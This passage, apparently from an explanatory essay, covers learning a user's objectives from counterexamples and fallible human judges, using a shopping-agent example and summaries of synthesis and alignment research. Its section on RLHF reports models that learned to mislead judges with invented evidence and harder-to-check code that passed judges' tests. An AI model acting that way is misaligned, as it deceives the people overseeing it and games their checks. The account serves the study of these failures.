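One remedy for missing features is to include more of them from the start. Suppose the shopping sketch also lets the solver mark each of ten product categories as "always ask". The objection to the 15-dollar medicine then no longer rules out every completion, but it leaves half of the 25 × 2¹⁰ = 25,600 now possible. Only one of those 12,800 is exactly what the person wants. Under many of the others, the agent would also ask about every book or every bag of rice. If the sketch allowed exceptions for particular prices as well, the solver could satisfy the objection with a rule against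 spending exactly 15 dollars.

Padhi, Millstein and colleagues measured this effect in program synthesis in *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019). They ran five tools on 180 problems, trying six increasingly expressive languages for each problem. Every tool failed with a richer language on some problems that it could solve with a simpler one. The table shows one tool's results on one problem.

| Language for the answer | Rounds | Time |
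|---|---|---|
| Equalities only | no solution | – |
| Adds comparisons such as "less than" | 19 | 0.32 seconds |
| Adds addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 seconds |
| Adds multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 seconds |
| Adds multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 seconds |
| Full integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 seconds |

With full arithmetic, the tool found the same answer as with multiplication by a constant, but it needed 31 more rounds. A richer language contains more wrong candidates that fit every example so far, and the verifier has to refute each one the solver proposes.

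When a richer language made this tool slower, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67% of cases, and those slowdowns came mostly from the larger search. The number of rounds rose in another 27%. A verifier can run 88 rounds in about a minute, but a human judge has to raise another objection in each extra round, so even this less common effect could add a lot of work.

The problem has no general solution. Padhi and colleagues prove that for any number of examples m, there is a language expressive enough that every solver will fail on some problem unless it gets more than m examples, even if it gets the most helpful examples available.

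Searching simple and rich languages together helps the solver find a simple answer if there is one. A tool that did this solved more problems than the winner of a 2018 competition and was five times as fast on average. The shopping solver could likewise try rules about price and rating before rules about categories. But a person, unlike a verifier, may accept a simple answer that is wrong, such as (60, 4), because they have not needed medicine yet.

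### Letting the sketch grow

The sketch can also start small and grow when an objection shows that something is missing. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026) describes a way to do this with a language model that writes software. The sketch in that paper is a document, partly in prose, that sets out the rules the software should follow.

When the software gives a wrong answer, someone first checks whether the sketch already covers the case. If it does, only the code needs repair. If a rule is missing or mistaken, an operator approves the right answer, the model adds the "minimum general rule" that the case justifies, and the operator reviews the new wording. The process moves to the next case only after the software gives the approved answers to this case and a set of earlier ones, and a person or a capable model confirms that its answers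 follow the sketch.

An application that recommends cats demonstrates the method. One owner wants a large, fluffy, affectionate cat but has an allergy. The software recommends a Persian, which matches the preferences, but the approved answer is a Siberian, which in the application's invented data also suits the allergy. The sketch gains a rule that preferences never override a hard requirement, which also applies to other owners and breeds.

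Deciding how general to make a rule takes judgment. After the objection to the 15-dollar medicine, "ask before buying this medicine" would be too narrow, and "ask before buying anything related to health" might include toothpaste. The person meant "ask before buying medicine", but the purchase alone doesn't show that. The person therefore has to explain the objection, which an ordinary counterexample loop never requires.

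Castle and Rubeck ran the method with GPT-5.4-mini on 14 cases they had prepared. Eight of these exposed a missing or mistaken rule and became counterexamples. They then compared three ways of producing the final software. All three versions passed all eight counterexamples, so the table compares them on 21 cases the model had not seen.

| How the model produced the software | Unseen cases passed |
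|---|---|
| Rebuilt it from the original sketch and the accepted examples | 14 of 21 |
| Rebuilt it from the reviewed sketch | 17 of 21 |
| Kept the existing code and repaired it after each case | 16 of 21 |

The results suggest that written rules carry over to new cases better than raw examples. But this was one run with one model and one order of cases, and a difference of three could easily be chance. Even the best version failed four unseen cases after passing every approved one. In a separate run, the model received a complete specification at the start and passed all 21, which favors writing down all the rules in advance when that is possible.

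The reviews may be as important as the rules. They revealed that the model had added rules that no approved case had yet justified and removed parts of the sketch that it should have kept. Without them, a growing sketch could mix the model's guesses with the person's decisions. A sketch that can always grow also has no fixed number of completions, so the simple proof that the loop must end no longer applies.

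### Specifications in ordinary language

Ordinary language can express almost any objective, and AI developers already use it to do so. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, uses principles, rules and examples to describe how the company's models should behave. Such a document resembles a very expressive sketch in which the holes are the unsettled meanings of words. A rule to ask before buying medicine takes one short sentence, but the agent still has to decide whether vitamins or cough sweets count as medicine.

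In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps and contradictions in these documents. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then had language models write requests in which two of these values conflict, such as following the user's instructions and serving the interests of the user's business. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

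This produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. In more than 70,000 scenarios, the answers differed substantially across most of the models.

To test whether such disagreement points to flaws in the specification, Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models' answers against the April 2025 Model Spec. Three models judged the answers by majority vote.

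| Scenarios (1,000 of each) | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five quite different answers all fail, the specification may not allow any answer, as was the case with the shopping sketch after the 15-dollar medicine. In one such scenario, the user asked for potentially dangerous information that also had legitimate research uses. Refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering broke the safety rules.

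If five quite different answers all pass, the specification leaves the choice between them open. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and some only refused, but all complied with the specification. A developer who preferred the more helpful answer would have to add a rule.

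The judges often disagreed too, with pairs reaching the same verdict on only 68 to 77% of answers. In one scenario, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and one answer left both out. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission itself a breach of the rules on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the text, not from oversights.

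The scenarios were designed to create conflict, so these percentages do not show how often the specification fails in ordinary use. The five models also came from the same company, so they could all fail because of something in their training, even if the specification was clear. The examples are stronger evidence than the rates because a reader can check the conflicting principles directly.

The scenarios could also serve as questions for the people who write the specification. He and Dragan chose roads on which the plausible rewards disagreed. A developer could pick requests on which the models disagree, decide the right answer and clarify the specification. But each new principle may conflict with any existing one. A document with 100 principles has 4,950 pairs that could conflict, and adding one more principle creates another 100.

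## What happens when the human judge errs

The simple proof that the loop must stop depends on every answer being correct, but people make mistakes. They can miss a failure, so the solver never receives that counterexample. They can object to something they actually wanted, which gives the solver a false counterexample. They can also contradict themselves, for instance by judging the same purchase differently on different days.

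### Missed failures

The damage from a missed failure depends on how the solver treats the lack of an objection. If the person had overlooked the 70-dollar purchase from a seller rated 5 in round three of the shopping example, the loop would have stopped with a price limit 20 dollars too high. But the solver would have deleted nothing, so a later objection could still have corrected the limit.

If the solver counts silence as approval, the same oversight makes it delete every rule that would have required asking about that purchase. These are the 15 rules with a limit of 20, 40 or 60 dollars, including the correct one, (60, 4).

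Counting silence as approval is tempting because it lets one click answer many questions. *Learning from partial correction* (Dasgupta and Luby, 2017) studies an expert who sees a small part of a candidate, such as six species from a proposed family tree. If all c details in that part are right, the expert accepts them together, and the solver records c correct answers. Otherwise, the expert fixes one wrong detail. Learning still succeeds if the expert always fixes the most glaring flaw, but it may take up to about c times as long.

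That guarantee assumes the expert never accepts a flawed part. Someone who approves 30 receipts with one click gives the solver 30 answers, and one mistaken approval can make the solver discard the correct rule.

### One false complaint

Suppose the agent's first purchase is a 50-dollar item from a seller rated 5. The person would be happy with it, but misreads the price as 500 dollars and objects. The item has the same price and rating as the 50-dollar medicine, so the objection has the same effect. The solver deletes 15 of the 25 completions, including (60, 4), and proposes (40, 1).

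If the person can object only to purchases, the loop now settles on a rule that is too cautious. They object to a 30-dollar item from a seller rated 3, and the solver moves to (40, 4). This rule never makes a bad purchase, so the loop stops. The agent will keep asking about 50-dollar items from good sellers, and the person has no reason to connect this with a receipt they once misread.

If the judge can also object to needless questions, they will eventually say that the agent should have bought a 50-dollar item from a seller rated 4. Only rules with a limit of at least 60 dollars allow that purchase, and the solver has deleted all of them, so it reports that no completion fits.

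### A mistake or a missing feature

The solver gives the same report when the sketch is too poor. The objection to the 50-dollar medicine was truthful, but the solver recorded only a price of 50, a rating of 5 and an objection. The misread receipt leaves the same record, so no solver can distinguish the two cases using only the record.

Methods designed for unreliable examples have the same difficulty. In *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data*, Handa and Rinard (2020) drop the requirement that a program fit every example. Their solver looks for the program with the lowest loss, which in the simplest case is the number of examples the program gets wrong. It can then flag those examples as corrupted. But Handa and Rinard also recommend minimising the loss when all the examples are right and no available program fits them, so the remaining loss could come from bad examples or from a poor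 sketch.

Counting contradictions can at least narrow down the suspects. The person has given three answers:

- no to a 50-dollar item from a seller rated 5
- no to a 30-dollar item from a seller rated 3
- yes to a 50-dollar item from a seller rated 4

Ten of the 25 rules contradict exactly one of these answers. Seven cautious rules contradict only the "yes", and three others, (60, 4), (80, 4) and (100, 4), contradict only the complaint about the seller rated 5. No rule contradicts only the complaint about the 30-dollar item, so that answer is not the source of the conflict.

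The software can then show the person the other two purchases again. If they misread a receipt, they will probably notice this time. If they stand by both answers, the software can ask about another 50-dollar item from a top-rated seller, such as a book. Someone who objects to the medicine but not to the book is judging by a feature that the sketch lacks. If the person had instead changed their mind, their newer answers would agree with one another and conflict with the older ones.

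A very flexible sketch can hide the problem. If a rule can include exceptions for individual products, the solver can explain the misread receipt by adding one, and no conflict ever appears. Handa and Rinard offer a partial remedy, which is to minimise

loss + λ × complexity

λ sets the penalty for a more complicated program, so an exception has to account for enough answers to justify the added complexity. A single mistake usually won't justify an exception, but a single truthful objection to medicine might not either.

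### Reweighting instead of deleting

A solver can also keep every completion and change only the weight it gives each one. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017) analyse such a solver in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*. In each round it proposes a candidate, and the person either accepts it or points out a specific mistake. The person's response is correct with probability p, which must be above one half. A wrong response can be anything, even deliberately misleading.

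1. Give every completion a weight of 1.
2. Propose a candidate chosen so that, whichever mistake the person points out, the completions that agree with them hold at most half of the total weight. For a rule that decides whether to buy or ask, a weighted majority vote has this property.
3. Multiply the weight of every completion that agrees with the response by p, and the weight of every other completion by 1 − p. Return to step 2.

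With p = 0.9, the misread receipt multiplies the weight of the correct rule, (60, 4), by 0.1 and the weight of each of the ten cautious rules by 0.9. The correct rule remains a candidate, with a ninth of the weight of each cautious rule. When the person says that the agent should have bought the 50-dollar item from a seller rated 4, the weights become equal again. One more truthful answer of this kind gives (60, 4) nine times the weight of each cautious rule.

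The number of answers this takes depends on how quickly the weights shrink. With N completions, the total weight starts at N. At most half of it is multiplied by p and the rest by 1 − p, so the total at least halves in each round. If one wrong completion holds more than half of the weight, this is true only on average. After K rounds the total is at most about N × 2^(−K).

The right completion agrees with a fraction p of the responses, so its weight after K rounds is about 2^(−H(p)K), where

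H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain it is whether a response is right. It is 0 if p is 1 and rises to 1 if p is one half. The right completion's weight shrinks more slowly than the total, and it accounts for most of the total after about

K = log₂ N / (1 − H(p))

rounds. The full theorem adds smaller terms to allow for bad luck. The table leaves these out.

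| Chance that a response is right | H(p) | Responses compared with a perfect judge | Responses for a million completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 times | about 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 1.9 times | about 38 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 8.4 times | about 168 |
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 34 times | about 690 |
| 0.51 | 0.9997 | about 3,500 times | about 69,000 |

A judge who is wrong one time in ten has to answer fewer than twice as many questions as a perfect one. The number of questions rises steeply as the error rate p approaches one half, where the answers carry no information.

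### What the guarantee requires

The sketch has to allow the right completion. If it doesn't, the solver will give the most weight to the wrong rules that contradict the fewest answers. The solver also uses p, so someone has to estimate how reliable the person is.

Above all, each response must have an independent chance of being right. The algorithm relies on this most at the end, when it repeatedly proposes each finalist and counts how often the person accepts it. For an overall failure rate of 5% and a single finalist, the formula gives 15 repetitions at p = 0.9 and 231 at p = 0.6. Repetition helps when someone misreads a receipt, since they may well get it right on a second look, but not when they wrongly believe that sellers rated 4 are always reliable, since they will give the same answer every time.

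Missed failures also count as errors, because the person is supposed to accept only the right candidate, so p is unlikely to stay constant. The first candidates make obvious mistakes, but (80, 4) is wrong about only a narrow range of purchases. A person looking through a month of receipts could easily find nothing wrong. Their reliability could fall from 90% to below 50% as the solver gets close to the right rule.

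Errors can also make the solver's work harder. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe apply their method to rankings, such as a person's order of preference among search results. If every response is right, the solver can find good proposals efficiently by sampling from the rankings consistent with the responses so far, but if some are wrong, it has to sample rankings in proportion to their weights. For some error rates, no efficient method can do this unless two classes of problem that computer scientists generally believe are different are in fact the same.

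### When enough examples will do

*Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (Handa and Rinard, 2021) addresses the related question of when a solver that minimises loss will find the right program as the number of unreliable examples grows. For a finite set of programs, it is enough that the inputs eventually separate the right program from every other one and that the errors leave different outputs distinguishable.

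The shopping agent could fail either condition. It fails the first if nobody ever orders anything above 60 dollars, because then no number of answers will separate (60, 4) from (80, 4), even if they are all true. It fails the second if the errors make every output the same, as they would if the person approved every purchase without looking at it.

The proof also shows that the best loss for an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge would give the recorded answer if the program were right. If every error is equally likely, this amounts to counting the recorded answers that the program contradicts.

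A person judging an agent probably misses bad actions more often than they object to good ones. Suppose the person objects to 60% of bad purchases and 2% of good ones. An objection is then 30 times as likely after a bad purchase as after a good one, while silence is only about 2.5 times as likely after a good purchase as after a bad one (98% against 40%). The solver should therefore give an objection much more weight than silence, which avoids most of the harm from treating silence as approval.

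Handa and Rinard (2020) tested a solver on text-processing problems from a 2018 program synthesis competition. With a loss suited to the errors, it could usually find the right program even when every example contained an error. This worked because a typical error, such as a missing letter, leaves the rest of the text intact. A mistaken "yes" or "no" has no correct part to learn from, which is one reason to ask people for explanations as well as verdicts.

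Handa and Rinard's guarantee assumes that the inputs don't depend on the program the solver is looking for. Counterexamples break this assumption, because people choose them based on the program they want. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe let the person choose which of the system's mistakes to report, but they require each of the person's own errors to be independent of the earlier ones. Neither guarantee covers a person who chooses the cases and also keeps repeating the same error.

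### Mistakes that repeat

In *Robust Interactive Learning*, Balcan and Hanneke (2011) consider a judge whose answer about each case is fixed, so repeating a question gives no new information. The solver shows the judge a batch of cases and asks for one with a particular label. A shopping agent could likewise show its owner a batch of purchases and ask for one the owner would object to. With a perfect judge, a solver that asks such questions needs exponentially fewer answers than one that learns from random examples.

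Most of that advantage disappears when some answers are wrong. Let η be the noise rate, the share of cases on which even the best rule in the sketch disagrees with the judge. To find a rule whose own share of disagreements is at most η + ε, a solver may need a number of questions of order

d × η²/ε²

where d measures how rich the sketch is. If the best rule disagrees with the judge on 10% of cases, getting within one percentage point of it multiplies d by 100. Getting within a tenth of a point multiplies it by 10,000.

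Balcan and Hanneke's algorithm does most of this work at the end. It first finds a rule with an error rate of roughly ten times η, which takes relatively few questions. To find it, the algorithm asks the judge about several random batches of cases and discards only the rules that fail on a substantial share of the mistakes the judge reports, so one false complaint cannot remove the right rule.

The noise rate includes both the judge's errors and cases that the sketch cannot express, so this method can't tell the two apart either. The method also measures success by agreement with the judge. If the judge consistently approves a kind of purchase that they would regret, a rule that copies this mistake scores better than one that avoids it.

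### Goals and biases

When a person makes the same mistake consistently, their behaviour alone cannot show that it is a mistake. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's biases.

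Many different combinations of what a person wants and how they act on it produce the same behaviour. Suppose someone always objects to purchases above 60 dollars. They may want a 60-dollar limit and be good at applying it, want the opposite and always do the reverse of what they want, or want nothing in particular and object out of habit. More observations don't help distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same objections.

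Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem is not solved by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the evidence equally well. The absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to describe a person's real goals and biases separately.

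One reply is that we can combine behaviour with assumptions about what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves conclude that learning what people want requires assumptions that observation cannot supply. People often make such assumptions. When a chess player gives away their queen, for example, onlookers assume a blunder, not a wish to lose. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's condition that p is above one half is another such assumption. A person who is right 90% of the time gives the same answers as someone who wants the opposite and is wrong 90% of the time, and only the condition rules out the second interpretation.

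It can be reasonable to assume that the human judge is right more often than not. This rules out a person who always does the reverse of what they want, but it isn't enough to identify which of the judge's answers are mistaken.

Another reply is to learn the biases from tasks where the person's goal is known and correct for them elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 with simulated people, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. However, the neural network that modeled the person's planning was imprecise, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

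### Training that misleads the judge

A judge's errors can also get worse during the loop. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to score highly on an automatic prediction of what people will approve of. The study's models were small and are now old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

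In a study by Wen and colleagues, one model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. They trained the question-answering model using either judgments of similar answers or general preferences from a public website. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

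| Task and source of the reward | Judges' error rate before and after training | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly changed. The judges were just as diligent after training, still using the full three minutes for each question and spending slightly longer on programs. But the wrong answers now came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one.

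If these error rates were 1 − p, the change in programming would raise the number of responses needed from about 10 times that of a perfect judge to nearly 190 times. At an error rate of 58.5%, the guarantee would no longer hold. In step 3, the solver gives more weight to completions that agree with the judge. If the judge is wrong more than half the time, this tends to move weight away from the right completion, and asking more questions makes things worse. A developer who knew the judge was wrong this often could reverse every verdict, but they would need the right answers to discover it.

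The error rate is not exactly 1 − p, though. These judges assessed one output at a time, whereas p describes a response to a whole candidate, which could behave differently in thousands of cases. The rates are also averages over 250 questions. An average error rate of 45.7% could mean that almost everyone was wrong about some programs and almost everyone was right about the rest, in which case asking more people about the first set of programs would only confirm the wrong answer.

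The study is also weak evidence about what careful judges can do. Its judges had only three minutes to assess answers about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), while the correct answers came from people without a time limit. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead of seeming correct, the models improved at their tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The flaws in the reward therefore seem to have caused most of the problem, and better judgments would reduce it.

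### Experts on hard questions

More time and expertise don't always produce reliable judgments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes to score each group of 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss it.

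Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If two judges are each right with probability q and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 53% agreement would mean that each was right about 62% of the time. With p = 0.62, a solver needs more than 20 times as many answers as it would from a perfect judge.

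After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, but only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared these judgments with those of researchers from the other pair, so the figure does not just reflect agreement between people who had talked to each other. Across all levels of confidence, agreement was 49%, no better than before. Discussion therefore seems to have helped most by showing which judgments to trust.

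The final TASTE test uses 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals. The 77% is the usual figure for expert accuracy on TASTE, but it applies to comparisons chosen for being clear.

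The recorded discussions also show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Another look or a short explanation could resolve these disagreements. In 23% they had different expectations about what would work, which an experiment might settle. But in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, so neither was necessarily mistaken. A solver that treats this kind of disagreement as noise will search for a single objective that the researchers don't share.

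### Repeating questions and adding judges

Repeating a question helps only when the judge's errors are random slips. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 78% of the time. But asking every question three times is inefficient. The solver then needs about 12 times as many answers as it would from a perfect judge, compared with 8.4 times as many if it reweights the rules after each answer and moves on to a new case. Repetition makes more sense for answers that conflict with others, or for an objection that would remove most of the remaining rules.

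A second judge can catch some mistakes that the first would repeat, but not the mistakes they both make. If everybody misjudges the same fifth of cases, adding judges can't raise accuracy above 80%. The judges also have to want the same thing. A friend could check whether the owner of the shopping agent misread a receipt, but not whether 60 dollars is the right limit.

For judgments as hard as those in TASTE, a second person still seems a better second judge than an AI system, though the AI might be cheaper. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested on TASTE, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance. Models' judgments also changed when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order, with stated probabilities shifting by up to 25 percentage points in some cases.

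### Taking answers back and asking why

The solver should also be able to undo the effect of an answer. It can record the person's answers and reweight the rules, or run backup searches that leave out some answers, as Net10Q does to handle inconsistent answers from network engineers. With either method, the simple proof that the loop must stop no longer holds, as when a solver drops outdated answers.

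Some answers should still be final. If the person says that the agent must never empty their bank account, a run of careless approvals should not outweigh that answer. Handa and Rinard's 2020 paper describes a suitable compromise, in which the solver minimises the loss over all the examples but must keep it within a set limit on a chosen few. If the limit is zero, the program has to get those few exactly right. The person should check these examples with particular care, because a mistake in one has the same effect as a false complaint in the original loop.

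When answers conflict, the quickest remedy is often to ask the person to explain. The software can show the two 50-dollar purchases side by side and ask why the agent should have bought from the seller rated 4 but not from the one rated 5. "I misread the price" calls for dropping an answer, "that one was medicine" for extending the sketch, and "I can afford more now" for starting a new loop. Castle and Rubeck's operators already review the wording of each new rule and could settle such conflicts at the same time.

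This works only if there is a conflict to notice. A person who always trusts sellers rated 4 will give consistent answers, even if many of those ratings are fake. The solver will settle on (60, 4), and more questions about receipts will only confirm it. A record of what happened after each purchase, such as which items arrived broken or had to be returned, could reveal the mistake. The person may then decide that they wanted a minimum rating of 5 all along.
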